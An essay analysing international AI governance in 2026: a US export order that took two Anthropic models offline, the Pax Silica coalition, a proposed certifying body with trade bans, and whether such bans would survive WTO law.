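On 12 June 2026, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, sent a letter to Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The letter immediately required the company to have a licence to provide two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone, including Americans. Public access to Fable 5 returned after 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

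The trigger was reportedly that security researchers at Amazon had found a way past the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary, and the letter followed within a day or so. Anthropic complained that Lutnick had given no details of the security concern. Its relations with the government were already bad because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on how its models would be used.

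The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on the "deemed export" rules, under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. It is unsettled whether these cover someone abroad who types questions into a model. Rasser, citing a *Harvard Law Review* analysis, notes that the software never leaves the American server. The Commerce Department had long advised cloud companies that letting a foreign customer use computing power remotely was not an export. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority.

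The order worked at once, despite doubts about it. The 2018 act exempts most decisions under it from the usual public comment and court review, so an order sent by letter can take effect the day it arrives. The government had in effect stopped the release of a frontier model, although Congress has passed no testing law that would let it do so. But it could not block the release selectively. Rasser calls such emergency orders "blunt tools" and wants Congress to create a security review agency whose findings allies could eventually recognise.

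The allies reacted mostly with alarm. Zach Meyers, of the Brussels think tank CERRE, said that countries could find themselves in an "extremely vulnerable position" if they lost access to advanced models, according to the Associated Press' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). Mark Carney said the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify". The distrust predated the order, since the European Commission was already planning measures to promote home-grown technology. But the order gave governments a concrete example of what they feared, days before American executives asked the G7 to accept American leadership on AI.

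### Pax Silica's founding text

The Trump administration's attempt at a supplier group is called Pax Silica. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The aim is to secure the supply of everything AI needs, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres, and to depend less on China, which the declaration does not name.

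The text, reproduced in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), consists of intentions and beliefs. The signatories "intend to further strengthen economic and national security cooperation" and, on technology, "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners". The closest the text comes to export controls is "We understand the importance of cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies". The policies remain national, and no signatory promises to adopt a particular control.

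The declaration also has none of the clauses that usually point to a treaty, such as ratification, entry into force or a way to settle disputes. Unusually, it doesn't contain a disclaimer either. A joint statement on AI that the United States and Israel issued a month later does have one, stating that it "does not create legally binding rights or obligations" (U.S. Department of State, *Joint Statement of the United States and Israel*, 2026).

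The negotiations with the EU fill that gap. When several EU governments had reservations, the European Commission told them that Washington had given assurances that the declaration was not legally binding and carried no financial obligations, according to Agence Europe's *Pax Silica no new date for green light from EU27*. The Commission then wrote in a statement to the member states that the declaration was "not legally binding". It added that joining would not affect the EU's export controls or its freedom to regulate, as Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* reported. Because the wording and the negotiating record agree, a court would almost certainly treat the declaration as a political commitment.

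France was the main sceptic. Agence Europe's *Semiconductors* reported that French opposition alone had stopped the Commission from getting a negotiating mandate on 27 March. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reports that France disputed this but called the initiative an attempt to colonise Europe. Agence Europe later counted seven countries with reservations that day, which gives the French denial some support.

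The European Commission signed the declaration for the EU on 25 June 2026, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), less than two weeks after the order against Anthropic. The European Parliament did not have to consent because the declaration was non-binding.

Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) argues that leaving could still hurt the EU. The initiative has a proposed $250 million fund and a training programme with Stanford University, and suppliers might treat countries outside it as less reliable partners. Such pressures can make a rule binding in practice, but there is still little evidence of that here. The $250 million was American foreign aid that the State Department said it intended to allocate, and Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish that any of it had been spent. Bean, in *The Purpose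 and Promise of Pax Silica*, generally supports the initiative but found few tangible results by the summer. With so few results so far, a country would lose little by leaving.

### How many countries have joined?

Published counts of Pax Silica's members differ because the initiative now has several texts with different signatories.

| Text | Date | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 |
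| Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership | June 2026 | 35 |
| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | 10 |

The figure of 25 comes from *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by ITIF, a Washington think tank. Verfassungsblog counts 24 in late June, including the EU, so one more government may have signed over the summer. Bean counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, which makes 25 without Taiwan. Taiwan may be taking part without having signed the declaration.

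Thirty-five governments, including some outside Pax Silica, signed the second text, the AI Opportunity Statement, at a summit in Washington in June. In the version published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, they "support the adoption of policies and frameworks that advance technological innovation" and "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment". These commitments are also political, and they point away from mandatory testing. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation.

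Anyone hoping to turn Pax Silica into the safety body that the AI executives proposed would already have members, meetings and access to the chip supply chain. But its members joined to sell and build more AI, and the declaration does not mention testing models for dangerous abilities. A government could add a testing law without breaking its commitments, since the joint statement also refers to "secure and trusted" AI, but it could not claim that Pax Silica required one.

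### "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing"

In August 2026 the State Department was preparing a letter telling the 35 governments to choose between the American coalition and China's rival framework. Reuters obtained an undated draft, and *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its contents. The draft calls signing the Pax Silica Declaration "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". It does not name China, but it says a signature "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations, as quoted in *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. An American official told Reuters that countries that signed up for both would be excluded from the coalition.

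Kazakhstan, which has minerals that chip makers need, had caused the alarm by joining Pax Silica in June and then China's framework. It is the only country known to have joined both. Reuters could not find out when the letter would be sent or whether officials would change it first, so the draft is evidence of what those officials wanted, not of a settled policy.

The letter would have no legal effect. The Pax Silica declaration has no clause on exclusive membership and no procedure for expelling anyone, and one signatory cannot add a condition afterwards by writing to the others. If China's framework means the World AI Cooperation Organization, Kazakhstan could even be legally bound to that organisation but not to Pax Silica, because only the organisation was founded by treaty.

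Washington can exclude a country without an expulsion clause, because it convenes the meetings and can stop inviting that country. It also decides on chip licences, including those for Kazakhstan, one of the countries to which the Commerce Department extended its chip controls in 2023. A threat to refuse licences would put much more pressure on a country than the threat of losing a seat at a summit. The draft, as reported, threatens only exclusion from the coalition.

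### The San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica came closer to an export-control group on 15 November 2026, when some of its members signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported nine signatory governments. The State Department's release, as reported in the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), lists ten: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Ten is almost certainly right, because that list comes from the government that hosted the signing and names each country.

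The declaration sets out a common way to identify the sensitive technology and critical infrastructure that need protection. Sensitive technology means goods, software and know-how whose theft or transfer could give a hostile country a military or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and data systems. The signatories also proposed five working groups, including one on the security and resilience of AI.

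Its language remains political. The signatories "affirm" that protecting these assets is a "shared endeavour", and they call themselves participants and "aligned partners". They call for stronger enforcement, but of national policies. Bureaucracy Times points out that they did not specify how they would carry out their commitments or how anyone could judge the results.

Compared with the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the ten governments have completed about half of the first step. They have agreed on what kinds of things to protect, but they have not published a list specific enough for a customs officer to use or agreed to respect one another's refusals to export. Two of the most important suppliers also did not sign. Taiwan makes the best chips, and the Netherlands makes the machines used to produce them. The Netherlands had joined Pax Silica in June, so the working groups could bring it in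 later.

### How buyers get around a supplier

A country can escape a supplier's conditions by doing without its goods or by finding another source, and for AI the other source is usually China. Huawei and other Chinese companies make AI chips that are less powerful than Nvidia's, but they can link many of them together and accept higher electricity bills. They have to work without ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines, because the Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell them to China. American controls have held Chinese chip makers back, but have also given them customers who would once have bought from Nvidia. In 2025, Washington banned and then again allowed sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Chinese officials then discouraged their own companies from buying it.

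Models are easier to replace than chips. Chinese companies publish the weights of some very capable models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. A government that lost access to an American model because of its testing laws could use one of these instead. American export law generally doesn't cover published software, so even an American developer could exempt a model from export licensing by releasing its weights.

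Smugglers are another source. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. The range is wide because successful smugglers leave few records. In December 2025, federal prosecutors in Texas announced that they had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries' data centres, often legally.

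Better tracking would help. The State Department has proposed a system for verifying cargo, starting in Panama, with up to $50 million in funding. Bean suggests that its data could help enforce export controls. Licensing officials can also insist on inspecting the data centres where buyers install the chips. Large clusters are much harder to hide than single chips, so a testing condition on chip sales might reach most developers of frontier models outside China, even if thousands of chips were diverted.

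Lost trust is harder to repair. When the Commission agreed to join Pax Silica, it also sought confirmation that the EU could buy advanced chips "without any export restrictions", Agence Europe reports. The EU was asking to be exempt from the pressure that would make a supplier group effective. Every sudden cut-off gives customers another reason to pay for a second source, even an inferior one, and the pressure weakens as they do. A supplier group would probably last longer if it published its conditions, gave notice before refusing anyone and let the buyer answer, none of which the letter to Anthropic did.

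### Who could bind the United States?

Export controls also do not bind the largest supplier, the United States, at home. An American licence condition can require a company in Abu Dhabi to have its models tested, but not a company in San Francisco that releases a model to Americans. Anthropic's American customers lost access in June only because the company could not separate them from its other customers.

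Washington can also change the conditions without asking its partners. When President Trump allowed sales of the H200 to China, Dutch and Japanese firms were still giving up Chinese sales of chip-making machines at Washington's request. Their governments had no legal claim, since the understanding of January 2023 was at most a political commitment. (Whether refusing to trade with outsiders breaks World Trade Organization rules is a separate matter.)

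In principle, the allies have leverage too. The Dutch government could refuse licences for ASML's machines, and South Korean companies make much of the fast memory that AI chips need. But ASML's machines contain American parts, and both countries depend on the United States for their defence. Neither has threatened to withhold these supplies to make Washington accept a rule on AI.

China came closer in October 2025, when it announced sweeping licence requirements for rare earths, the metals used in many magnets and electronic parts. China refines most of the world's supply. Trump threatened additional tariffs of 100%. After he met Xi in South Korea on 30 October, China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export blacklist to thousands of subsidiaries of listed companies. Each government changed its export rules because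 the other could cut off something it needed. The same pressure might hold both to a testing rule, but only until one of them found another supplier.

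## Can conditions of membership bind the states that join?

An organisation can refuse to admit a country until it changes its laws. No country has to apply, but if membership is valuable enough, governments will pass the laws to get in. China reviewed thousands of national rules to join the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2023 a group of researchers proposed the same method for AI, with trade in AI products and chips as the reward. Their proposal is still the most developed design for an AI body that certifies countries.

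### How the International AI Organization would work

The proposal comes from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. At the time, the EU's AI Act was still a draft and governments were planning their first summit on AI safety. The twelve authors, who came from universities, think tanks and Microsoft, called the body the International AI Organization (IAIO). It would work as follows:

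1. A group of governments sets up the organisation, which writes minimum standards for national AI law together with national regulators.
2. The organisation checks whether each country has adopted the standards and can enforce them, much as FATF reviews laws on money laundering. If so, it certifies the country.
3. Certified countries stop importing products that contain AI from uncertified ones. They can also stop exporting chips and other inputs to them.

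The organisation certifies countries rather than companies. Each government supervises the developers in its own territory, and the organisation monitors a company only if that company's government asks it to. This arrangement is partly meant to protect secrets, since foreign inspectors inside a leading developer could learn how that developer trains its models.

As one possible standard, they suggest that countries require licences for large training runs, for the companies behind them and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer. Their example of a large training run, 10^24 operations, is now out of date, and they expected to have to adjust it. The EU's threshold is 10^25 and California's 2025 law on frontier models uses 10^26, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power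 Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026).

Harack's 2024 slides, *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, describe a basic and a strong version of certification. In the basic version, certified countries choose whether to restrict trade with uncertified ones. In the strong version, a country must write the restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. The original paper treats this as an option, but Trager, Kreps and Harack's summary of their paper, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, makes the import ban one of the standards from the start.

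No government has set up such a body, though Sam Altman's July 2026 proposal also involved certifying countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) contrasts the IAIO with an agency that would monitor companies and computing clusters directly and might inspect them itself. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes certifying AI systems rather than countries, with countries recognising one another's certificates through existing accreditation networks.

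Certifying countries, as the IAIO would, is harder to evade than certifying individual systems, but it is less fair to careful developers in badly regulated countries, who would be shut out along with careless ones. Schwab and colleagues review a dispute about whether EU rules change AI models worldwide or only the paperwork that developers prepare for European customers. Under the IAIO, special paperwork would not help a developer whose country lacked a certificate.

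### When does joining pay?

Imagine three countries, A, B and C, with invented scores:

- Each country gains 3 points a year from AI trade with each partner.
- A country that doesn't require testing gains 4, because lax rules save its developers money and attract new ones.
- Each country without testing costs each of the other two 3, because accidents and misuse cross borders.

If none of the three countries requires testing, each gets 6 from trade and 4 from lax rules but loses 6 to the risks its neighbours create, which leaves 4. If all three require testing, each gets 6. But any one of them could then drop its testing law and get 10, as long as the other two kept trading with it.

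The trade bans are supposed to remove that temptation. The table gives C's score in each situation, assuming that C also refuses to trade with uncertified countries if it is certified.

| What A and B do | C's score if certified | C's score if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Both are certified and both ban trade with outsiders | 6 | 4 |
| Both are certified but only one bans trade | 6 | 7 |
| Both are certified and neither bans trade | 6 | 10 |
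| One is certified and bans trade with outsiders | 0 | 4 |
| Neither is certified | −6 | 4 |

A country gains by joining only in the first row. More generally, it gains if trade with members is worth more to it than trade with outsiders and lax rules combined.

This makes the organisation hard to start. If A and B go first and ban trade with C, each drops from 4 to 0 until C joins. Trager and colleagues suggest giving countries some lead time before the bans become compulsory. A and B could then keep trading with C during that time and would drop only to 3. C would have a reason to join before the deadline if it believed that the bans would start.

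The strong version matters most once all three are members. Suppose C stops enforcing its testing law and loses its certificate. In the basic version, A gets 3 if it keeps trading with C and 0 if it cuts C off, so it is tempted to keep trading. If B reasons the same way, C gets 10 for cheating. In the strong version, A would lose its own certificate if it kept trading with C, and B would then have to stop trading with A. A would lose as much from B as it gained from C. C can therefore expect both of them to cut it off, which would leave it with 4 instead of the 6 it gets by enforcing its law, so it has no reason to cheat.

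But the strong version can also collapse faster. Suppose lax rules are worth 8 to C, perhaps because it hosts the leading developers. C then leaves, because 8 is more than 6. A now gets 0 as a member and would get 4 by dropping its testing law and trading with C. If A leaves too, B is left alone at −6 and leaves as well. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a few key markets could trigger such a cascade.

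### Would it need a treaty?

The plan does not assume a founding treaty. According to a footnote, the arrangement "does not require the granting of specific authorities through treaty", because countries would comply to protect their trade. Harack lists this among the plan's advantages.

However, they leave the legal form open. They consider a UN organisation like ICAO, a public-private partnership and an independent non-profit, and use the non-profit in their outline. They also want governments to agree on the structure within six months of a summit, and cite the 1944 conference that created ICAO as evidence that negotiators can work that fast. That conference finished in little more than a month, but it produced a treaty that did not take effect until 1947.

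Most of the plan would work without a new treaty. A Swiss foundation could write the standards and issue the certificates. The trade bans would be national laws, and Congress could keep an American veto over the list of certified countries, as it did for designations of countries with weak money-laundering controls.

As with parallel laws, though, a country that repealed its ban would lose its certificate without breaking a legal promise. A country that lost its certificate unfairly would also have no claim under international law to get it back. The conditions would be binding in domestic law while the statutes remained in force, and in practice while countries valued access to the members' markets enough to comply.

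### What countries have changed to get in

A country joins the WTO on terms it negotiates with the existing members. China's negotiations took 15 years, and it joined in December 2001. In its accession protocol, China made promises that most older members never had to make. For example, it agreed to abolish export taxes on all but 84 products and to let the other members review its progress every year for eight years. By its own count, the Chinese government went through more than 2,300 national laws and rules to make them comply.

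At the OECD, committees of existing members review a candidate country's laws against the organisation's standards and tell the country what to change. Chile passed four laws in 2009 to satisfy these committees. One made companies criminally liable for bribery, and another gave the tax authorities access to bank records. Chile joined in May 2010.

The European Union sets the most demanding conditions for membership. A candidate must adopt the whole body of EU law, which negotiators now divide into 35 chapters, and any existing member can block progress.

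WTO and EU accession both end in a treaty that contains the new member's promises. A country joining the OECD must also join a treaty, the 1960 convention, but it makes many of the required changes first, and many of the standards behind those changes are never legally binding. The OECD's method is therefore the closest of the three to the IAIO's.

The Kimberley Process, the non-binding diamond scheme, is an even closer precedent for the strong version. Its members must have laws that bar trade in rough diamonds with non-members. In July 2004 the scheme removed the Republic of Congo, which was exporting far more diamonds than it could plausibly mine. It readmitted the country in 2007.

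A large market can also certify other countries by itself. The EU does this with privacy law, and companies can send personal data to an approved country without extra safeguards. South Korea's approval was held up because its data protection regulator was not independent. South Korea made the regulator independent in 2020, and the EU approved the country in 2021.

### What happens after entry

Conditions have the most force before a country joins. When South Korea applied to the OECD, it promised to bring its labour laws up to international standards. It became a member on 12 December 1996. Two weeks later, the governing party met at dawn without the opposition and passed a law that made dismissals easier and delayed the recognition of rival unions. Strikes followed, and parliament revised the law in March 1997. The OECD kept Korean labour law under special review until 2007.

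The political scientist Ulrich Sedelmeier studied the eight formerly communist countries that joined the EU in 2004. Judging by the European Commission's infringement cases, they complied with EU law better in their first four years than almost all the older members. Gerda Falkner and Oliver Treib looked more closely at labour law in four new members and found that parliaments had passed the required laws, but that these often remained "dead letters" because workers could not easily enforce them. Infringement cases mostly concern missing or faulty legislation, so both findings can be true.

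The EU cannot expel a member that stops meeting the conditions of membership after joining, but it can withhold money. In December 2022, its governments froze about €6.3 billion for Hungary over corruption and the rule of law.

China's record is mixed too. WTO judges ruled in 2014 that its export duties on rare earths broke the accession protocol, and China abolished the duties in 2015. It also lost a case over access to its card payments market in 2012, but no American card network processed domestic payments there until 2020. In January 2018 the US trade representative told Congress that the United States had been wrong to support China's entry on terms that had proved ineffective.

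WTO and EU members keep their seats even when they break the rules, whereas the IAIO could withdraw a certificate in any year. This would let it keep pressure on states after they join, but only if the other members were willing to lose the trade.

### Politics and powerful states

Certification would determine who can sell AI in the members' markets, so governments would be tempted to deny it to rivals and grant it to friends. Trager and colleagues accept that governance is difficult, and propose a board that includes technical experts, civil society groups and countries without frontier developers. The board could also reserve seats for the leading AI states, as the IAEA's board does for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. Reserved seats might persuade the United States and China to join, but would also give both a say in their own certification.

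The EU's experience with American privacy law suggests that a certifier will struggle to exclude a very large partner. The EU's top court struck down the Commission's approval of data transfers to the United States in 2015 and its replacement in 2020, both times partly because of American surveillance. The Commission approved a third arrangement in 2023, after the pressure had led President Biden to create a special court to hear Europeans' complaints. But he created it by executive order, which a later president can revoke.

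For AI, the effect of membership conditions depends largely on the United States and China. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals, predicts that trade restrictions like the IAIO's would strongly attract other states if countries such as these two adopted them. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that no government can credibly restrain its own companies unless China, or any other major AI power, is under a comparable commitment.

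Trager and colleagues reply that a smaller group could start and expand later. They also argue that powerful states would find the IAIO easier to accept than foreign inspectors, because their own regulators would keep control of their secrets. But that control makes it harder to check whether the regulators do their job. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify AI agreements, does not cover how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was enforcing its rules at home. It also leaves open what should happen after someone detects a violation.

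A group that started without the United States could deny American developers some customers, but its own businesses would lose access to many of the best models. In the example, the United States is the version of C that gains 8 from lax rules, and it also supplies much of what A and B want to buy.

### Military AI

The IAIO would cover only civilian AI, which excludes systems built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes such as military and intelligence work. The proposal gives three reasons for starting with civilian AI: companies do most of the leading research, governments already know how to regulate civilian industries across borders, and arms control is slow and often fails. It also argues that civilian safety rules would indirectly influence military systems, because armed forces build on civilian technology.

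The first reason still holds, but under this definition a government could avoid the standards by taking a project under its direct authority and calling it defence work. The IAIO would then have no mandate to examine the project, even if the system was as likely to escape human control as any commercial model.

### Finding the AI inside a product

The import ban applies to goods "whose supply chains embody AI" from uncertified countries. Customs officers can inspect a parcel of diamonds, but they can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car's brakes. Software is even harder to check, because AI now writes much of the world's new code and the finished program may carry no trace of the model that wrote it.

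Trager and colleagues point to the timber trade, in which auditors follow certified wood from forest to shop. They mention technical standards for recording a digital file's origin and any alterations, and recommend exploring a registry of advanced chips with unique identification numbers. They acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. A chip registry would help with the export ban, but neither the registry nor a file's record of origin would reveal which model had contributed to a car or a program if the manufacturer did not disclose it.

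A narrower ban would be easier to enforce. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that a coalition of democracies use border measures against uncertified AI agents sold as services. Members could require proof of a service's origin and block payments to sellers without it. The ban would still miss models that people download and run themselves. The paper also predicts that chip controls will weaken as developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, leaving access to customers as the main incentive.

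### How many countries could get a certificate now?

Schwab and colleagues examined the AI rules of 20 jurisdictions as of 30 July 2026. Their sample includes the EU, Britain, Japan, India and Brazil, but not the United States or China. They found 136 provisions on evaluating AI or verifying claims about it, of which only six were in binding law. Two of the six applied to the company that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's AI law. (The paper's abstract counts only the EU provision.) Ninety of the 136 provided for self-assessment, and thirty allowed for an independent evaluator. Most of the provisions on safety testing did not define a passing result.

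A second survey, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), gives a more favourable picture. Its leaders include Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the IAIO's authors. It assessed 24 countries from public information up to the end of August and looked for "relatively stable arrangements":

| Area | Share of the 24 countries |
|---|---|
| Laws, policies and ethical rules | More than half |
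| Independent verification and compliance review | More than 40% |
| Mutual recognition of certificates and cross-border enforcement | Fewer than 30% |
| Reporting of incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Control over risks and deployment | About a fifth |

These shares are probably too high to be a good guide to certification, because the survey also counts policies and institutions that impose no legal duty on a developer. It includes a warning against treating the results as a ranking. Both surveys leave out military AI.

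If the IAIO required independent testing before release, as the 2026 proposals do, no jurisdiction in the first survey would clearly qualify. The United States and China wouldn't either, because Congress has passed no testing law and China's assessments mainly concern forbidden content. If the IAIO instead accepted a legal duty on developers to evaluate their own models, the 27 EU countries and South Korea might qualify. A reviewer would still have to judge enforcement from a short record, since the relevant EU duties began in August 2025 and the Korean law took effect in January 2026.

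The number could rise quickly. Under bills already proposed in Kenya and Nigeria, a regulator would accredit AI auditors. Most countries have no frontier developer to supervise, so a testing law would cost their own industries little. The IAIO could also monitor companies for governments that lack the staff.

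## Would trade restrictions against outsiders be lawful?

Few countries could get a certificate today, so a ban on uncertified AI would shut out most of the world. Most of the countries affected belong to the WTO, whose treaties limit how its 166 members may treat one another's goods and services. A ban based on the supplier's country would probably break the treaties' basic rules, so its legality would depend on their exceptions.

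WTO law could also help an AI body that has no treaty, because it requires governments to base some of their regulations on international standards, including voluntary ones.

### What a ban would breach

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) governs trade in goods. Article I requires members to treat their trading partners equally. If a member lets in cars from one country, it has to let in similar cars from every other member on the same terms. Article XI prohibits most bans and quotas on exports as well as imports, so it covers a refusal to sell chips. China filed a WTO complaint against the American chip controls in December 2022.

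A separate agreement, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), covers services. The duty of equal treatment applies to almost all of them, unless a member has listed an exemption. The duty to let foreign suppliers in covers only the sectors each member has listed in its schedule of commitments. The WTO staff report *Trading with Intelligence* (2025) describes the development and use of AI as "at its core, a computer service". Of the 141 schedules, 84 include computer services, and about two thirds of those commitments place no special limits on supply from abroad.

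Under WTO rules, a complete ban on a service counts as a limit. In 2003 Antigua and Barbuda challenged American laws against online gambling. The United States had included recreational services in its schedule of WTO commitments without excluding gambling, apparently by mistake. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body treated the ban as a quota of zero.

WTO members have never settled which agreement covers some kinds of AI:

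| How the AI reaches the customer | Likely classification | What a ban would breach |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a car or other product | Good | Equal treatment and the prohibition on bans |
| As a download, such as a model's weights | Disputed | Depends on which agreement applies |
| As an online service, such as a chatbot | Computer service | Equal treatment, and any commitment to open the market |

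WTO members have argued since 1998 over whether downloaded software is a good or a service. The EU maintains that anything delivered electronically is a service, while the United States has been more open to treating some downloads as goods, which would give sellers stronger rights. The WTO's staff say the question is still open and that members have not discussed it for AI. A chatbot that gives medical advice is a harder case, because a government could class it as a health service, and far fewer countries have made commitments on health services.

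Governments may favour some partners through free trade agreements, but these must cover substantially all trade in goods between the parties, or a substantial range of services. A club that dealt only with AI would not qualify.

### How the United States lost and then won over shrimp

One WTO case concerned a scheme that certified countries, as the proposed International AI Organization would. A 1989 American law banned shrimp imports from countries that did not protect sea turtles from drowning in shrimp nets. To get a certificate, a country generally had to make its boats use turtle excluder devices, trapdoors that let turtles escape. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand brought the case.

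GATT Article XX excuses measures that serve certain purposes, such as protecting life, health, public morals or exhaustible natural resources. Its opening paragraph adds that a government must not use them to discriminate arbitrarily or to disguise protectionism. In *US – Shrimp* (1998), the Appellate Body accepted that the law protected an exhaustible natural resource. The United States lost because of how it had applied the law:

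- It demanded essentially the American programme, without asking whether other methods worked as well.
- It turned away shrimp caught with the devices if they came from an uncertified country.
- It negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas, but made no serious attempt to negotiate with the four complainants.
- It gave Caribbean countries three years to adapt and the Asian countries four months.
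- It gave applicants no hearing and no written reasons for a refusal.

The United States kept the law but began accepting programmes of comparable effectiveness and opened talks with countries around the Indian Ocean. Malaysia complained again and lost in 2001. The Appellate Body held that the United States had to negotiate in good faith, but could enforce the ban before reaching an agreement.

An AI coalition could follow the same method, but it would face a stricter legal test. It would have to justify its restrictions on grounds of health, life or public morals, and a government that invokes these grounds must show that its measure is "necessary". A complainant could argue that testing each imported model would work as well and restrict trade less.

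The American refusal of shrimp caught with the devices is an awkward precedent for a body that certifies countries instead of companies. A developer whose model had passed an accredited test, but whose country had no certificate, would be in the same position as a boat that used the device. The coalition's ban would be much easier to defend legally if it exempted such models, but it would then put less pressure on the developer's government.

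### Can a government simply invoke national security?

GATT Article XXI lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain situations. These include trade in nuclear materials, supplies for armed forces, and a "war or other emergency in international relations". The services agreement has a very similar exception.

For decades, no WTO panel (the small group that first decides a case) ruled on who judges whether the conditions for using the national security exception exist. Then Ukraine sued Russia for blocking Ukrainian goods in transit to Central Asia, and Russia argued that it alone could decide. Of the other governments that took a position, only the United States argued that panels could not review such measures, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Landmark ruling on the WTO national security exception*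 (2019).

The panel disagreed in April 2019, holding that a panel can determine for itself whether an emergency exists. If one does, a government may define its own essential security interests in good faith, as long as its measures have a plausible connection to them. Russia met this test and won. The case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* calls that outcome unusual for a WTO dispute. Oxford Law Blogs (2019) supports the review of emergencies but criticizes the panel's broad reading of "essential security interests".

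Later panels used a similar approach, and governments mostly lost:

| Case | Measure | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Qatar against Saudi Arabia (2020) | Saudi steps that kept a Qatari broadcaster from protecting its rights against a pirate channel | An emergency existed, but it did not excuse the failure to prosecute the pirates |
| China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey against the United States (2022) | Tariffs on steel and aluminium | No emergency |
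| Hong Kong against the United States (2022) | A requirement to label Hong Kong goods as made in China | No sufficiently grave emergency |

The United States appealed the 2022 rulings against it and still maintains that only the member taking a security measure can judge it.

Under these precedents, a general concern that foreign models are untested would not be an emergency in international relations. A major cyberattack by another government might be one, and could justify a ban that followed it. Article XXI also permits action under the UN Charter to maintain peace and security, so states could block untested models without breaching trade rules if the Security Council ordered them to.

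### When a voluntary standard gains legal weight

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers compulsory product rules, which it calls technical regulations. If relevant international standards exist, Article 2.4 requires members to base their technical regulations on those standards, or on whichever parts apply, unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the members' legitimate aims. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that follows the standard for such an aim is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

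Peru used Article 2.4 to challenge an EU rule that reserved the name "sardines" for a single European species. A voluntary standard allowed sellers to use names such as "Pacific sardines" for the species that Peru exported. The standard came from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a food standards body that two UN agencies had set up without a separate treaty. The Appellate Body ruled for Peru in 2002, and the EU changed its regulation. Standards from an AI body without a treaty could have the same legal effect if the body qualified as an international standardising body.

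A dispute about tuna clarified what that requires. In parts of the Pacific, tuna swim below dolphins, and some boats catch the tuna by surrounding the dolphins with nets. The United States refused the "dolphin-safe" label to tuna caught this way. Mexico argued that Article 2.4 required the United States to use the definition from a regional dolphin agreement, which allowed the method if no dolphins died or suffered serious injury.

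The WTO Appellate Body rejected this argument in *US – Tuna II* (2012). The dolphin agreement did not count as a standardising body because a new country could join only if the existing parties invited it by consensus. A standardising body must be open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members, without discrimination and "at every stage of standards development". It may require an invitation only if the invitation follows automatically once a country expresses interest.

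The body's standard-setting activities must also be "recognized", which is a fairly easy test to meet. The body does not have to be a formal organisation or work mainly on standards, and a single standard may be enough. Wide participation helps, as does following the principles that WTO members agreed in 2000, which include transparency, impartiality and attention to developing countries. International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Tuna* (2012) observes that the judges made it easier in some respects for a body to qualify, but examined the quality of its procedures more carefully.

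A coalition of democracies would fail the openness test, and so would the network of AI institutes if it chose its own members. China's World AI Cooperation Organization would have a better chance because any state may join without conditions, although China would be unlikely to admit Taiwan, which is a WTO member. The simplest solution for a closed group would be to write a test method and take it to ISO, the Swiss association that already publishes AI standards. Other countries would have to be able to take part in ISO's work on the method, so they could change it.

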